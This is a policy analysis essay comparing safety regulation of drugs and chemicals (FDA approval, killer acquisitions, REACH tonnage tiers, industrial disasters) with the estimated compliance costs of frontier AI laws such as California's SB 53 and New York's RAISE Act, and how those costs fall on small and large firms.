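Larger companies still win approval more often. In decisions since 2021, the FDA approved almost 80% of the biggest companies' applications for novel drugs and 60% of everyone else's, according to Pink Sheet's *Big Pharma Companies Have Higher US FDA Approval Percentage Than Everybody Else*. This gap doesn't prove favouritism, because a company with many drugs can drop a weak one before it applies, while a company with only one may have to take the chance.

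### Why small firms still invent most new drugs

Small firms' role in drug research has grown, although the early studies might lead us to expect that they would almost disappear from it. IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025) defines small companies as those that spend less than $200 million a year on research and have less than $500 million in revenue. In 2005–2009 such companies originated 43.5% of the new drugs launched worldwide. By 2020–2024 their share was 65%, or 58% without drugs launched only in China.

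The total number of new drugs has recovered too. Companies launched 270 in the United States in the five years to 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), compared with 233 in the five years before the amendments. The two counts use different definitions, and the industry now spends far more on research. But the counts make it hard to argue that a demanding efficacy standard permanently prevents new drugs from reaching the market.

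Small firms can develop drugs because they don't have to pay the whole cost themselves. A typical biotechnology company has one promising idea and little or no income. It raises money from investors for a small early trial, then uses a good result to raise more for a larger one. It can also license the drug to a large company in return for payments upfront and at each stage of development, plus a share of sales.

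The common standard may help with this. Investors can't easily judge a young company's laboratory work, but they and large drug companies can compare the results of well-run trials. A credible test can therefore help a newcomer as well as cost it money, as in the earlier example of an unknown firm with a good product.

Small companies also tend to choose work with a lower fixed cost. The IQVIA Institute found that they get more from their research than larger companies do, despite lower success rates, because their trials are faster and less complex. *New insights from 15 years of novel U.S. emerging biotech and pharma*, a review by the consultancy ZS, counted 124 U.S. launches of a company's first new drug between 2011 and 2025. Of these, 56% were for rare diseases, which usually allow smaller trials. The standard may therefore still discourage small firms from working on common diseases,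 where a trial can need thousands of patients.

Fewer small firms stay independent. They filed the FDA application for 126 of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States in 2020–2024, or 46%. Over the past decade, 176 small companies launched a new drug there themselves. IQVIA Institute followed what happened to them:

| Outcome after launch | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the drug and stayed in business | 69 | 39% |
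| Sold the company to a larger one | 58 | 33% |
| Licensed the drug to a larger company and stayed in business | 21 | 12% |
| Other outcomes, including failure | 28 | 16% |

ZS found a similar pattern. Of the small companies it followed, 87% launched their first drug without a partner, but larger firms later bought 49 of them, mostly within two to four years.

These sales happened after FDA approval, so the cost of the approval trials can't be the only reason for them. Marketing is also expensive. A company typically needs 20 to 40 sales representatives for a rare-disease drug, according to ZS, and may need more than 200 for a drug that treats a brain or nerve disorder. Even with a weaker efficacy standard, many founders would probably sell to a company that already had a sales force.

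In today's drug industry, then, the standard doesn't stop small firms from inventing, though it probably leads some of them to find a partner or buyer sooner. These figures don't show how many more would stay independent under a weaker standard.

The comparison with AI depends on whether a small developer could also sell its work before the most expensive stage. A drug company can sell a patent on one molecule and let the buyer pay for the largest trial. If an AI laboratory has to train a whole frontier model before it has anything to license, it must raise most of the money first. But the duties in SB 53 cost far less than a drug trial, since developers don't have to prove that a model is safe.

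### When the buyer ends the project

A sale to a larger company does little harm to competition if the buyer develops the drug. But the buyer has a reason not to if the new drug would take sales from one it already owns.

In the early 2000s, the American company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms, a rare and serious condition. It sold the drug as Acthar. Another company began to develop a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, for the American market. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 but didn't develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said the purchase had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to the monopoly.

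Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for the same behaviour across the industry in *Killer Acquisitions*. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, including what happened to each project when its owner changed. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if it treated the same kind of disease through the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's own drugs or projects.

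Drug projects similar to one the buyer already had were 23.4% less likely to continue after a sale than projects whose buyers had nothing similar. Before the sale, the two groups had developed at about the same rate. The difference appeared mainly where a new rival would have cost the buyer the most, because the buyer had few competitors or its own drug had many years of patent protection left.

Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the result. It also held for companies with a single drug, so it cannot be explained only by buyers keeping the best of several drugs. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which suggests that buyers were not mainly seeking to hire the scientists. The projects were also not already failing when the buyer acquired them.

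Size thresholds also affect drug company acquisitions. American companies must notify the competition authorities of mergers above a certain value. Purchases of overlapping projects bunched just below that value, while purchases of other projects did not. Buyers were also much more likely to end the overlapping projects they bought just below the threshold.

"Killer Acquisitions" (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimates that 5.3–7.4% of drug-company acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year, are made to shut down a potential competitor's project. The overall effect of these acquisitions on society is unclear, because the hope of selling to a large company encourages investors to fund new drugs. It may also encourage them to fund imitations of drugs that large companies want to protect.

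The study doesn't show that safety rules cause killer acquisitions. A high fixed cost could contribute by making it harder for a small firm to refuse an offer and continue alone. In that case, scrutinizing purchases by direct rivals would protect competition without lowering the standard for drugs.

### Lower fees for small firms

The FDA makes some allowance for company size. In the 2025 fiscal year, it charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. A business with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, can have the fee waived for its first application if it has no drug on the market yet. It still has to provide the same evidence as a larger company that its drug is safe and works.

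The waiver helps more when trials cost less. In the earlier blood-pressure example, it would save a sum equal to about 6% of the cost of the $72 million trial but more than a third of the cost of the $12 million one. However, a company gets the waiver late, because it applies only after it has paid for its trials.

Makers of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines, pay a yearly programme fee that has depended on size since 2017. The FDA measures size by the number of approved generics that a company and its affiliates own:

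| Approved generics | Share of full fee | Fee in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 10% | about $189,000 |
| 6 to 19 | 40% | about $757,000 |
| 20 or more | 100% | about $1.9 million |

Under these tiers, a company's annual fees rise by about $570,000 with its sixth approval and by more than $1.1 million with its twentieth. A company just below a threshold might therefore hold back a generic with low expected sales. But patients would lose only a cheaper copy of an existing drug, and the company would still have to meet the full quality standard for the generics it sells.

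*Peltzman Revisited* found that significantly more generic firms entered the market, and prices fell, after the 2017 law that introduced these tiers. It estimated that the benefit to consumers was greater than the loss from weaker incentives to invent new drugs. The law also changed how the FDA reviewed generics, so the lower fees for small firms may explain only part of the new entry. An advantage of fee relief as a model for AI is that it lowers a small firm's costs without exempting its product from safety obligations.

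### The meningitis outbreak of 2012

Compounding pharmacies did largely escape the federal standard. They mix medicines for patients who can't use a standard product, such as a child who needs a liquid version of a tablet. Requiring a clinical trial for one child's prescription would make no sense, so federal law exempted these pharmacies from drug approval and from the FDA's manufacturing-quality rules, and left most of their supervision to the states.

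The New England Compounding Center, in Massachusetts, in effect ran a drug factory under a pharmacy licence. In 2012 it shipped clinics in 23 states more than 17,000 vials of a steroid from batches contaminated with mould. Doctors injected the drug into patients' spines and joints to relieve pain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 people with fungal meningitis or other infections, of whom 64 died. Federal prosecutors later put the number of deaths above 100.

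The exemption was only part of the problem. Massachusetts required a prescription for each patient, and the company's staff evaded this rule by inventing patient names. The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006 but took no decisive action. Its authority was unclear because courts disagreed about whether a 1997 federal law on compounding was still valid.

Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013. Pharmacies that fill individual prescriptions kept their exemption. The law created a tier of "outsourcing facilities", which can make sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions. They don't need FDA approval for each drug, but they must follow the manufacturing-quality rules, accept FDA inspections and report serious side effects. They also pay a yearly fee, which is about two-thirds lower for businesses with sales of $1 million or less.

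The FDA became much more active. By January 2018 it had carried out nearly 500 inspections of compounders, issued more than 180 warning letters, and overseen more than 150 recalls. In the decade after the law, no American outbreak from compounded drugs came close to the 2012 toll. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the law worked, since outbreaks of that size were also rare before it.

Registration as an outsourcing facility is voluntary, and fewer than 100 facilities were registered a decade after the law. A pharmacy that makes drugs in bulk without registering loses its exemption and breaks the law. But unregistered pharmacies don't have to tell the FDA what they make or report side effects from most of their products, so the agency may not learn of a violation until a state inspector or a sick patient alerts it.

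## Evidence from chemicals

The European Union's main chemical law, a 2006 regulation called REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), requires a company to know more about a substance if it makes more of it. The evidence that a drug company must produce, by contrast, hardly depends on how much it expects to sell. Like a training-compute threshold, REACH's thresholds mostly measure the product rather than the firm.

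REACH replaced rules that favoured established products. Companies had to test a new chemical once they sold 10 kilograms of it a year, but they didn't have to test the 100,106 substances marketed before 1981. The inventor of a safer solvent could face costs that makers of the old one had never paid. Only a fifth of the pre-1981 substances had enough public data for a basic check of their risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018). REACH covers both old and new substances and applies from one tonne a year. The European Commission found that REACH's lighter demands below 10 tonnes, and a broader exemption for research, had encouraged companies to develop new substances.

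### Registration by the tonne

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it, as the Northern Irish regulator HSENI explains, so the table lists only what each tier adds.

| Tonnes per company per year | Main information added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical and chemical properties; usually also basic safety tests, such as skin irritation and genetic damage in bacteria |
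| 10 | A 28-day toxicity study in animals; a chemical safety report |
| 100 | Proposals for longer studies, such as 90-day toxicity and harm to unborn animals |
| 1,000 | Proposals for the most demanding studies, such as effects on reproduction and sometimes cancer |

Even in the lowest tier, duties depend partly on danger. According to the Irish regulator HSA, a company could omit the basic safety tests for a substance already on the market if the substance met neither of two warning criteria.

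A company's size affects its fee but not the data it must provide. At the last major deadline, in 2018, a large company paid €1,304 for a joint registration in the lowest tier, while a firm with fewer than ten employees paid €65. But ECHA's fee is a small part of the total cost. In the 100-tonne tier, the full fee for a joint registration was about €9,400, and the average cost of a registration at the 2013 deadline was about €69,000.

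Companies that register the same substance must work together. A newcomer has to ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered the substance and, if so, join that submission, as the German accident insurers' association DGUV explains. It must also share data from tests on vertebrate animals, which prevents companies from repeating them. If the shared data cost D, each company's own paperwork costs O, and n companies split the data cost equally, each pays

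O + D/n

If the data for a substance cost €90,000 and each registrant's paperwork costs €10,000, a single registrant pays €100,000, while three that split the data cost pay €40,000 each. ECHA received 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances at the 2018 deadline, or about three per substance. A small firm that is the only maker of a substance saves nothing, because it has nobody to share the data cost with.

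Sharing test data can also give established companies power over newcomers. The companies that own the data sell the right to use it through a "letter of access". The European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), a consultants' study, found that some of the 2010 cost-sharing rules were unfair and discriminatory, and that the price of letters was a particular problem for small and very small firms. Dye makers complained most strongly, because one small company might sell hundreds of dyes in small quantities and need a letter for each. A 2016 regulation requires data owners to itemise the cost of each study and list administrative costs separately.

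### What registration cost

The 2015 study used more than 1,600 survey responses from companies. It estimated that they spent €459 million to register 2,998 substances by the 2013 deadline, which covered quantities above 100 tonnes. New testing and information made up only 22% of this. More than half went on registration itself, including fees, consultants, staff time and letters of access. The rest went on safety data sheets for customers.

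The average cost was about €153,000 per substance, but costs ranged from €543 to €666,000. Small and medium-sized firms paid 5–25% more than large ones for each registration, according to a working document that the European Commission published with its 2018 report. Many large companies had learned the process at the first deadline, in 2010, and some had built software to exchange information with their customers. Smaller firms relied more on outside consultants, and 23% of smaller firms said suitable consultants were very difficult to find, compared with 13% of large firms.

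These figures understate the difference in burden because they don't take sales into account. If two companies in the same tier each pay €69,000, one that sells 100 tonnes of a substance pays €690 a tonne, while one that sells 900 tonnes pays €77. Tonnage tiers spare a small producer the duties of the tier above, but it still pays more per tonne than larger rivals in its own tier.

The law also cost more than officials had expected. The European Commission estimated that registering chemicals and passing on safety information cost €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion for the first two deadlines, against a forecast of €1.7 billion. The 2015 study forecast up to another €1.4 billion for the third deadline.

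Industry's forecasts were much further off. ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH*, from a group that campaigns for safer chemicals, says the trade association Cefic first expected REACH to cost €20 billion to €30 billion in total. A study for German industry warned that Germany could lose 2.35 million jobs in the worst case. The comparison isn't exact, because lawmakers later made the planned rules less demanding and Cefic's figure covered more than registration. But the gap is wide enough to justify caution about industry forecasts of what a new safety law will cost.

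The benefits are harder to measure. The Commission's estimate of about €100 billion over 25 to 30 years rests largely on scenarios from before the law took effect. A study of substances made in high and medium volumes found lower risk scores for workers, consumers and the environment, and 53% of companies in another survey said REACH had led them to improve their safety measures. But many registrations had serious data gaps, so requiring companies to submit information didn't guarantee that it was good.

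### Did small firms lose their place?

Before REACH, the Commission expected some concentration as companies stopped selling substances that weren't worth registering. Almost a third of companies in one survey later said that registration costs had led to the withdrawal of a substance they made or used. Among companies that only used chemicals, the share was about 16%.

The substances that companies withdrew for economic reasons were mainly specialty chemicals with small volumes and low profit margins, as you would expect with a fixed cost. Buyers usually found another supplier or substance. The European Commission found no evidence of major harm across the EU from the loss of these products, and only about a fifth of companies raised their prices to recover registration costs. Companies also rarely cut production to reach a lower tier.

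None of this measures entrenchment. The 2015 study reported fears that higher costs would force small firms out or keep new ones from entering, but it didn't count the firms that left or were kept out. Most small companies in the industry buy chemicals to use or mix, and don't have to register what a supplier has already registered for that use. This may explain why small and medium-sized firms made only about 16% of registrations before the last deadline, even though the industry has so many of them.

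The last REACH deadline covered quantities from 1 to 100 tonnes, where small firms should have been most visible. ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as REACH passes final milestone* (2018) reports that their share rose to 18%, less than expected. The number of substances registered was also far below an earlier estimate of 30,000. ECHA's Christel Musset suggested that European production had changed since the estimate and that companies had trimmed their product ranges.

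Marko Susnik, an adviser to an association of small businesses, doubted that the market could have changed so much, according to the Food Packaging Forum (2018). He feared that many companies had failed to register. The shortfall partly reflects lost products if Musset was right, but if Susnik was right, some of those products were still on sale without the required safety data. The low number could therefore support either of the two fears about proportionate obligations.

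### Exemptions for small quantities and small firms in the United States

American law gives relief for small quantities and, separately, for small companies. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it first makes a new chemical. The notice must include any safety data the company has, but unlike REACH, the Act does not require a standard set of tests.

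A company of any size can apply for a low-volume exemption if it will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of the chemical a year. The exemption shortens the EPA's review to 30 days, but the agency can still refuse the application if the chemical may be too dangerous. A European company that planned to make eight tonnes of a new chemical would have to provide more data, while an American one would have to wait for an official to review its case.

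Quantity turned out to be a poor measure of risk for some chemicals. In December 2024 the EPA made PFAS, a large group of chemicals, ineligible for the exemption. Because PFAS hardly break down, even a few tonnes can build up in water and in people's bodies.

Small manufacturers get relief from reporting. Large producers regularly tell the EPA how much of each chemical they make and how customers use it. A company is exempt if its annual sales, including those of its parent, are below $12 million. It is also exempt if those sales are below $120 million and it makes no more than 100,000 pounds of the chemical at any one site. A company with $10 million in sales can therefore make a million pounds of a chemical without reporting it.

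Small producers lose the exemption for chemicals that the EPA has already singled out for certain regulatory action. Many of these chemicals also have a lower reporting threshold, 2,500 pounds a year at one site instead of the usual 25,000. This is a sensible way to combine size with risk, but it depends on regulators first learning of the danger from somebody else.

### Do environmental rules favour large plants?

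REACH cannot yet settle whether fixed costs favour large chemical producers, because it is too recent and its effects on market structure are too poorly measured. Economists have studied this question for longer in American manufacturing, where pollution rules tightened sharply in the 1970s.

*The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares* (Pashigian, 1984) compared industries with different pollution-control costs. Where compliance cost more, the number of plants fell and average plant size rose. Labour's share of income also fell, as we would expect if firms needed more equipment to meet the rules. Pashigian concluded that the rules put small plants at a disadvantage.

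David Evans, who had developed the tiering model with Brock, disputed this conclusion in a 1986 comment in the same journal. Fixed costs favour large plants, but the law may also require less of small plants and inspectors may visit them less often, so we can't determine from economic theory alone which plants bear the heavier burden.

Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013) measured the combined result in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* They used confidential Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers conducted between 1974 and 2005, and compared plants in the same industry and year. Larger plants, and plants that belonged to larger firms, had higher pollution-control operating costs per unit of economic activity.

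The two results can both be true. Suppose full compliance would cost a small plant with $10 million in output $200,000, or 2% of its output. If exemptions and light enforcement mean that only half of such plants comply, their average spending is 1%. A plant with $100 million in output that always complies might spend $1.5 million, or 1.5%. Survey data would then show large plants spending a larger share of their output, even though full compliance would take a larger share from small plants.

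Pashigian also looked at how industries changed, while Becker and colleagues looked at what operating plants spent. A plant that closes because it can't afford new equipment doesn't appear in a later survey of spending. Operating costs also don't include the full price of that equipment, which may be the hardest cost for a small plant to cover.

The spending data weaken the entrenchment argument's claim that small plants usually carry the heavier load. They are less reassuring about pollution, since a plant may spend little because it has little to clean up, because the law exempts it, or because nobody makes it comply. Trebbi and colleagues found that light enforcement explained little of small firms' advantage across the economy. Pollution could be an exception, since agencies concentrate inspections on the largest sources, but we would need emissions data as well as spending data to tell.

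### Whether dangerous work moves to small companies

If liability becomes stricter, a large company may benefit from leaving its most dangerous work to a small company with too few assets to pay damages. This is easiest when the harm takes decades to appear, as many cancers do, because the small company may have closed by the time its workers fall ill.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this pattern by comparing growth in the number of small firms across industries between 1967 and 1980. They used workers' exposure to carcinogens as a measure of long-term danger and found that the number of small firms grew faster in the more hazardous industries. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20%.

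That effect is very large, and there are good reasons to doubt the exact number. The study compares industries and doesn't follow particular hazardous tasks from large companies to small ones. Industries that expose workers to carcinogens differ in other ways, and some may have gained small firms because of new technology or a general move towards outsourcing. A large company also gives up control when it hands over dangerous work, and courts may still hold it responsible. American law on contaminated sites, for example, can make a company pay to clean up waste that it hired someone else to remove.

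*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides a cleaner test. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the decision increased their toxic emissions by 5–9% compared with others. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control rather than higher production.

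This supports the mechanism that Ringleb and Wiggins proposed, but not their estimate of how large its effect is. It also shows that it matters whether a rule measures each subsidiary separately or the company as a whole. Measuring subsidiaries separately would let a large company behave like a small one, which is one reason the American reporting exemption counts the parent's sales.

### The explosion in West, Texas

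On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a small farm supplier in the town of West, Texas. About twenty minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It wrecked a nursing home, an apartment building and schools. Insured losses came to about $230 million, but the company had only $1 million of liability insurance.

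The company stored the fertiliser in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers. Two federal programmes require hazardous sites to analyse what could go wrong and plan for it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs one to protect workers, and the EPA runs the other to protect the public. Neither listed ammonium nitrate. Both list ammonia, which the company also stored, but OSHA's programme excluded retailers. The plan the company filed with the EPA covered an ammonia leak but not an explosion.

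Some rules did apply. OSHA had an older standard for storing ammonium nitrate, and it fined the company after the explosion for breaking it. But OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985. The law also required the company to tell the Department of Homeland Security about its ammonium nitrate, and it had not.

The case is therefore only partly about exemptions for small firms. A much larger retailer with the same chemicals would also have fallen outside the two main programmes. The company's size mattered more outside those programmes, because inspectors give a small site little attention and its owner can't pay for the damage from a disaster.

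The explosion doesn't prove that every such site needs expensive safety duties either. About 1,300 American facilities had reported holding ammonium nitrate. Suppose one of them would cause a similar disaster every 50 years, and that we value each death at $10 million. The total loss is then about $380 million, and each site's share of the expected loss is

$380 million / (1,300 × 50) ≈ $5,800 a year

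On these assumptions, keeping the fertiliser away from wood and other things that burn would probably be worth the cost at every site. A yearly $50,000 audit would be worth it only at an unusually dangerous site. West's was one, because homes and schools stood close by. Regulators could have found such sites more easily with a map than with the companies' sales figures.

### What tonnage misses

Tonnage is a reasonable first measure of danger because more of a chemical usually means more contact with it. But the harm from a substance depends roughly on

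Q × r × t

where Q is the quantity, r is the share that reaches people or wildlife, and t is the harm that each kilogram does when it gets there. Suppose a company sells 900 kilograms of a substance that is 2,000 times as toxic as an ordinary solvent. If the same share of each escapes, the substance does as much harm as 1,800 tonnes of the solvent. Yet REACH requires no registration for the substance and the fullest set of data for the solvent.

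The quantities also apply to each company separately, so ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms of a chemical, nine tonnes in total, without registering any of it. And REACH mostly assesses one substance at a time, although people are exposed to many at once.

The law makes up for some of this with rules based on hazard. Even companies that sold only a little over one tonne of a known carcinogen had to register it by 2010, the same deadline as for substances sold in quantities above 1,000 tonnes, according to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance's *What applies after 31.5.2018*. Authorities can also ban or restrict a substance at any tonnage. For the most worrying substances, companies may need permission for each use.

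But authorities can use these powers only if they know a substance is dangerous, and the lowest tiers produce the least information about hazards. The 28-day animal study isn't required below 10 tonnes, and a cancer study is never a standard requirement below 1,000 tonnes. Even a known carcinogen doesn't need a chemical safety report below 10 tonnes. The European Commission reviewed this gap separately and noted that requiring a report would give companies that use these substances more information about how people are exposed to them. Its 2018 report left open whether small firms could afford the extra requirements.

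A planned revision of REACH might have settled this, but the European Commission has dropped it. The Commission announced the revision in 2020 and completed a first version in September 2025, which its review board rejected that month. In November 2025, the Commission told the Dutch parliament that it still intended to propose a targeted revision (European Commission, 2025), but on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said it would not.

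The Commission can still change REACH's technical annexes without a vote by the European Parliament. It could use this power to require more data for small quantities of chemicals, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). It could also add an extra safety margin for the combined effect of many chemicals, an idea that Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, considers still worth watching. In September it was unclear which changes, if any, the Commission would make.

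Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision to drop the reform, while environmental groups opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. Large producers would have had a reason to support at least the extra testing of small quantities if they had expected it to drive out their competitors. Their trade groups' position suggests that they saw the new duties mainly as a cost. However, those groups also represent smaller companies, and the reform would have affected large producers in many other ways.

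## What AI safety duties cost and whom the cost keeps out

The EU's REACH chemicals regulation cost far less than the industry expected and more than the European Commission expected. Forecasts for AI laws deserve the same suspicion, but we have little else to use. California's law is eleven months old and New York's takes effect in January, so there are no surveys yet like those banks have answered for a decade. We have to estimate costs from hours of work, hourly pay and the price of an audit, and the audit price is mostly guesswork.

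### Hours, pay and the regulator's bill

One of the few compliance estimates for a frontier AI law comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Its *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* used several language models to estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply with the RAISE Act, based on the text before the 2026 amendment. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly one full-time employee.

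Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, used chatbots to estimate the compliance time for a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed for frontier developers. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Trade associations also called the official figure too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the $100.61 an hour that Rinehart quotes for lawyers, even the lower sum would pay for almost 5,700 hours, more than the department expected for all 15 companies.

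Rinehart seems to go too far in taking the models' answers as a sign that officials underestimate these burdens. A chatbot prompted to act as a compliance officer has no accounts on which to base its estimates, and the three answers for the federal rule differ by a factor of four. Rinehart also cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which found that some official paperwork estimates were far too high and others far too low.

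The hours are still useful as a rough ceiling for paperwork if we price them generously. The highest rate in Rinehart's article is $395 an hour, for a contract software engineer. The top estimate for the RAISE Act then costs

2,810 hours × $395 ≈ $1.1 million

Audits are harder to price because the industry is too young to have a going rate. Price is not the only objection to them. The draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act's parent bill, also called for licensed outside auditors, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports the trade group NetChoice's complaint that they would endanger trade secrets.

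Developers may also have to pay for their own supervision. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, large frontier developers in New York will file disclosure statements every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs, which California doesn't require. For a sense of scale, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Justice Department expected the July version of SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. The September amendments sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature, so the department's share of the work is now smaller.

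If New York's office also costs $2 million and five developers split the bill equally, each pays $400,000. If they split it by revenue, a company with 1% of the group's revenue pays $20,000. So whether this is a fixed cost depends on how New York divides the bill.

### A frontier laboratory and a mid-sized developer

These sums can be compared with the cost of building a frontier model. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide written in support of the bill, cites an estimate by Heim and Koessler that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) that the companies it covered were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training.

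A newcomer also has to pay for more than the final training run, including experiments that fail. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, mostly on work other than the final training of models it released.

The two kinds of firm in the table are based on the FRONTIER Act's spending tests. A company that barely reaches the top tier has spent $10 billion on AI over three years, or $3.3 billion a year. One that barely reaches the middle tier has spent $333 million a year. The table includes the full $1.1 million of paperwork for each firm, and the other costs are assumptions.

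| Yearly cost | Frontier laboratory | Mid-sized developer |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, reports and records | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Outside auditors and assessors (assumed) | $10 million | $1 million |
| Share of the regulator's costs (assumed) | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $11.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Total as a share of the AI budget | 0.35% | 0.75% |

The burden is about twice as heavy for the mid-sized developer as for the larger one, which is expected with a fixed cost, but it is small for both. In the entry model with nine identical firms, a cost of 0.75% reduces the number of firms by 0.04. If the audit cost the mid-sized developer $10 million instead of $1 million, its total would rise to 3.5% of its budget. Even that would be a weak reason to abandon a project of this size.

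A company in the lowest tier only has to file reports. If these take 1,140 hours, Claude's estimate for the federal reporting rule, they cost $450,000 at $395 an hour, or 0.6% of a $70 million training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) asserted without figures that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs, and this calculation seems to support that for American frontier developers.

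This conclusion could be wrong because the table leaves out the cost of the safety work itself, such as testing models and protecting their weights. If a mid-sized developer's framework commits it to spending another 5% of its budget on such work, that adds $17 million a year, several times the table's total. SB 53 lets developers choose their commitments, so much of this cost is voluntary. Less of it would be voluntary under the FRONTIER Act, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

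Breaking the bill's transparency and reporting rules could also cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A 30-day violation could cost as much as $30 million, or 9% of the mid-sized developer's yearly budget and 0.9% of the frontier laboratory's.

A safety law adds less cost for a company that already does what it requires. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. This seems to give incumbents an advantage over newcomers, who have to start from nothing. The law also makes incumbents publish their frameworks, however, so a newcomer can read several good examples before writing its own.

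*SB 53 FAQs* argues that a company already complying with both New York's RAISE Act and a bill proposed in Michigan should be able to comply with California's law cheaply, because each of the California law's main transparency requirements also appeared in at least one of the other two. The company would have less work to do on the documents, but lawyers would still have to check every deadline and definition. New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York's law may diverge further from California's.

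One proposed California ballot measure would impose a much heavier regime, creating a commission to review companies' protection plans and evaluate planned increases in AI capabilities. The California Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, generally paid from fees, assessments and penalties. If that cost were $30 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $6 million, more than double the mid-sized developer's total in the table.

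Of the frontier laws already in force, the EU's AI Act seems the most likely to deter a small challenger. Its upper tier starts at 10^25 training operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run of that size costs about $7 million. If a laboratory with a yearly budget of $20 million trained such a model and spent $1.1 million on paperwork, the paperwork would take 5.5% of its budget, seven times the share for the mid-sized American developer. The Act's simplified procedures for small firms should reduce this share, but the size of the reduction depends on how the European Commission applies them.

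### A start-up that builds on someone else's model

Most AI start-ups don't train frontier models. They buy access to one or download an open-weight model, then adapt it for a purpose such as answering dentists' phones. The American frontier laws cover only companies that have trained a frontier model or started to. New York's law also exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

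These laws therefore cost such a start-up nothing directly, but it might pay indirectly if its supplier raises prices. Suppose the frontier laboratory in the table earns $1.7 billion a year, the minimum for the top tier, and passes on its entire $11.5 million cost. Its prices would rise by about 0.7%, and a start-up that spends $500,000 a year on access to the model would pay about $3,400 more.

Other AI rules cost start-ups more. California has developed rules under its consumer privacy law for businesses that assess people's personal data or use automated systems to make important decisions about them. According to Rinehart, the state's economists expected a risk assessment to take 120 hours and cost $6,768 in the first year. They expected the changes needed for automated decisions to take up to 360 hours of programming, or $32,810. They expected each later year to cost 15–30% as much as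 the first.

For a start-up that needs $2 million to enter the market, the first year of compliance would cost $39,600, or 2% of its entry cost. If it hired outsiders at the market rates Rinehart quotes, it would pay $160,000, or 8%. Including later years, each at 30% of the first-year cost and discounted at 10% a year as before, raises the totals to about 8% and 32% of the entry cost. In the nine-firm example, these added costs would reduce the number of firms by between 0.4 and 1.3.

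These estimates are high, because the privacy law exempts many small companies unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians or make their money mainly by selling data, and the state narrowed the rules before adopting them in September 2025. Even so, a modest rule that applies to every dentist's software supplier can discourage more entry than an expensive one that applies only to companies with a billion dollars to spend. People who worry about start-ups would do better to look at modest rules that apply widely.

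### Where the European figures come from

Two much larger figures often appear in this debate, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats both. It cites Laurer and colleagues (2021) for the claim that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and Koh and colleagues (2024) for compliance costs as high as €400,000 for some types of system.

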